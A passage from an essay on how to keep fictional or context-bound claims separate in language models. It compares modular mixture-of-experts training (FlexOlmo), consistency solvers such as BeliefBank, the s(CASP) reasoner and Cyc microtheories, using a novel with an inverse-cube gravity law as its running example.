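Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, go further and train the parts separately. They start with a model trained on public text. Each owner of a private collection adds a module to a copy of this model and trains only that module and its entry in the router. The finished modules are then combined into one mixture-of-experts model without joint training. Shi and colleagues used seven collections, including news, code, Reddit posts and creative writing. The combined model, with up to 37 billion parameters, improved on the public model by an average of 41 per cent across 31 tasks.

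An operator can leave out any module at any time. This guarantees that the text used to train the module no longer has any influence, because no other weights were trained on it. Gradient routing does not guarantee this, so researchers have to measure any influence that remains.

Removing a module is therefore a simple test of independent change. Suppose one module contains only the gravity novel. Researchers ask about real planets with the module in place, then remove it and ask again. Any answer that changes must have depended on the novel. If the author then publishes an edition with a fourth-power law, the developers can retrain that module alone and leave the weights behind every other context unchanged. Answers in those contexts might still change, because the module's entry in the router is retrained with it, and the router may send the new version questions that it did not send the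 old one.

While a module is active, nothing keeps its claims apart from the others'. At each layer, FlexOlmo calculates

*y* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ · *M*ᵢ(*x*),

where *M*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of module *i*, *p*ᵢ is the weight the router gives it, and the sum covers the few modules chosen for that token. The next layer receives only the total. In a much simplified case, the public module adds 4 points to "a quarter" and the novel's module adds 3 points to "an eighth". If the router gives the novel's module a weight of 0.6, "a quarter" gets 1.6 points and "an eighth" gets 1.8, which a model would turn into probabilities of 45 and 55 per cent. With equal weights, "a quarter" would win by 62 to 38. A bridge rule between formal contexts names the claims that may pass, whereas this sum blends whatever the modules produce.

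The operator can't solve the problem by switching off the public module, because the novel takes most of its facts from the real world and the other modules were trained to work alongside the public one. FlexOlmo also divides its modules by type of text. Its creative writing module mixes thousands of fictional worlds, so giving each context its own module would require a finer division than anyone has tried at this scale.

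### Repairing answers with a solver

Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and makes its answers consistent afterwards. BeliefBank, a 2021 system by Kassner and colleagues, stores a model's answers in an outside memory and looks for the lowest-penalty way to make them agree. Mitchell and colleagues point out that BeliefBank works only with models that judge statements true or false, and that people have to write the constraints between statements by hand.

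In a system of this kind, let *a*ᵢ be the model's answer to statement *i*, *w*ᵢ its confidence in that answer, and *x*ᵢ the answer after repair. The solver chooses the *x*ᵢ that satisfy all the constraints and minimise

cost = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · [*x*ᵢ ≠ *a*ᵢ],

where the bracket is 1 if the answer has changed and 0 if it hasn't. Suppose a model accepts three statements about gravity:

| Statement the model accepts | Cost of rejecting it |
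|---|---|
| Doubling the distance cuts the pull to a quarter | 0.9 |
| Tripling the distance cuts the pull to a twenty-seventh | 0.6 |
| The pull depends on one fixed power of the distance | 0.8 |

The answers can't all be true. Rejecting any one of them restores consistency, and the solver rejects the twenty-seventh because that carries the smallest penalty. This repair is right for the real world. But if the questions were about the novel, it is wrong even though the result is consistent, because the solver has removed the only answer that followed the novel's law.

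Giving each context its own constraints would prevent this. The problem for the novel would also require the solver to accept that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. The solution with the lowest penalty is then to reject the statement that gives a quarter, for a penalty of 0.9, and keep the other two. The problem for the real world would have its own copy of each statement, so "a quarter, in reality" and "an eighth, in the novel" would never conflict. Constraints that link the copies could serve as lifting rules. One might require that if dropped cups fall in reality, they also fall in the novel, with a set penalty for breaking the link.

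Someone would still have to write those constraints and assign each question to a context. The solver also corrects only the answers that pass through it. If the model plans a space mission without submitting each intermediate claim to the solver, its uncorrected dispositions still influence the plan.

*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) promotes a more recent system, an open reasoner called s(CASP), that can represent alternatives directly. It supports both assumptions that hold in different possible worlds and constraints that rule out inconsistencies. The pair of rules "*p* if not *q*" and "*q* if not *p*" has two solutions, one with *p* and one with *q*. If *p* is the square law and *q* the cube law, the reasoner can explore each without combining them. But adding a second pair of rules,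 for a Moon of rock or of glass, would bring back the mixed worlds that maximal consistent subsets produce. To prevent this, the program would need further rules that tie the glass Moon to the cube law.

### Translating claims into Cyc

Cyc already has named contexts and rules between them, so one could try to connect a language model to it. Lenat and Marcus proposed several ways to do this in 2023. Cyc could check a model's statements and look for arguments against them. It could also derive millions of common-sense statements that people rarely write down, such as "people believe that cats can breathe", for developers to train models on. When a model had only guessed a conclusion, Cyc could supply a chain of reasoning for it.

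In the proposal closest to microtheories, Cyc would look for false statements in text before a model trains on it and, where possible, make them true by adding their context. "The Moon is made of glass" might become "in this novel, the Moon is made of glass". It is doubtful that training on the corrected text would confine the claim to the novel, because warnings at the top of synthetic documents did so little, though a qualification within each sentence might work better.

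In the other direction, a language model could translate sentences into CycL, Cyc's logical language. Cyc would repair each translation, assign it a context, and check whether it could already prove or disprove the claim. Cyc can also turn its own assertions into English. Developers could have the model translate that English back into CycL and correct it against the original assertions, which would improve its translations over time.

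Lenat and Marcus tried the first step with GPT-3, a model from 2020. They gave it a question asking whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on a particular day. The output looked almost right at first, but it had the date touching the object, left out "you", and used several terms that did not exist in Cyc or had the wrong kind of argument. They still thought such a draft might be easier for Cyc to start from than the English sentence alone. Current models are much better at formal languages, so we can't infer much from this example about how often they would make the same mistakes.

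Even a perfect translation of a claim into logic doesn't help a program decide which context the claim belongs in. "The Moon is made of glass" is easy to translate, but it can't be identified as a line from a novel from the sentence alone. A program would have to get that from the rest of the document, and then decide whether the claim belongs to this book, the whole series, or a character who is mistaken.

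Tudor and colleagues wrote in 2025 that combining Cyc with language models had been "purely an idea for the future". They and others have built smaller systems in which a language model translates conversation into logic for s(CASP) and translates the conclusions back. One chatbot moves from *Titanic* to *Catch Me If You Can* because Leonardo DiCaprio is in both, and its rules treat films that share an actor as related topics. These systems show that translation can work in a limited setting, but a chatbot about films needs only a few kinds of statement and does not have to choose among thousands of contexts.

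### What explicit boundaries cost

An editor can read which claims an explicit context contains, see why a conclusion followed, and move a misplaced claim. No arrangement of weights has matched this advantage. But somebody or something has to place every claim in a context. Lenat and Marcus estimate that Cyc's tens of millions of assertions took a few million hours of work, so people entered perhaps ten an hour. They also estimate that the internet holds ten trillion sentences. At Cyc's rate, placing even a millionth of those by hand would take a million hours.

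A program could translate claims and place them in contexts faster, but its errors would add up. If it handles each claim correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, an argument from ten claims will have all its premises right in about 90 per cent of cases. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps, and if each step used a new claim, all the premises would be right in only about 37 per cent of cases. Cyc's tool for flagging contradictions would catch some of the errors, but it would miss a claim that puts an invented observatory in a real street, because that claim contradicts nothing.

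Lenat's remark that 99.9 per cent of *Dracula* follows the rules of the real world suggests that a context may need to store only its exceptions. For a novel with its own law of gravity, a glass Moon and an invented observatory, a small outside store could list those facts under the novel's name, and the language model would supply the rest from its weights. This is close to SERAC with a label on each entry, and if the user or the application names the context, no classifier has to guess it from the wording. The store would also need the consequences that the model is unlikely to work out for itself, such as the unstable orbits of planets. Editors could find these by questioning the model about the novel, and add an entry wherever its answers wrongly apply real physics.
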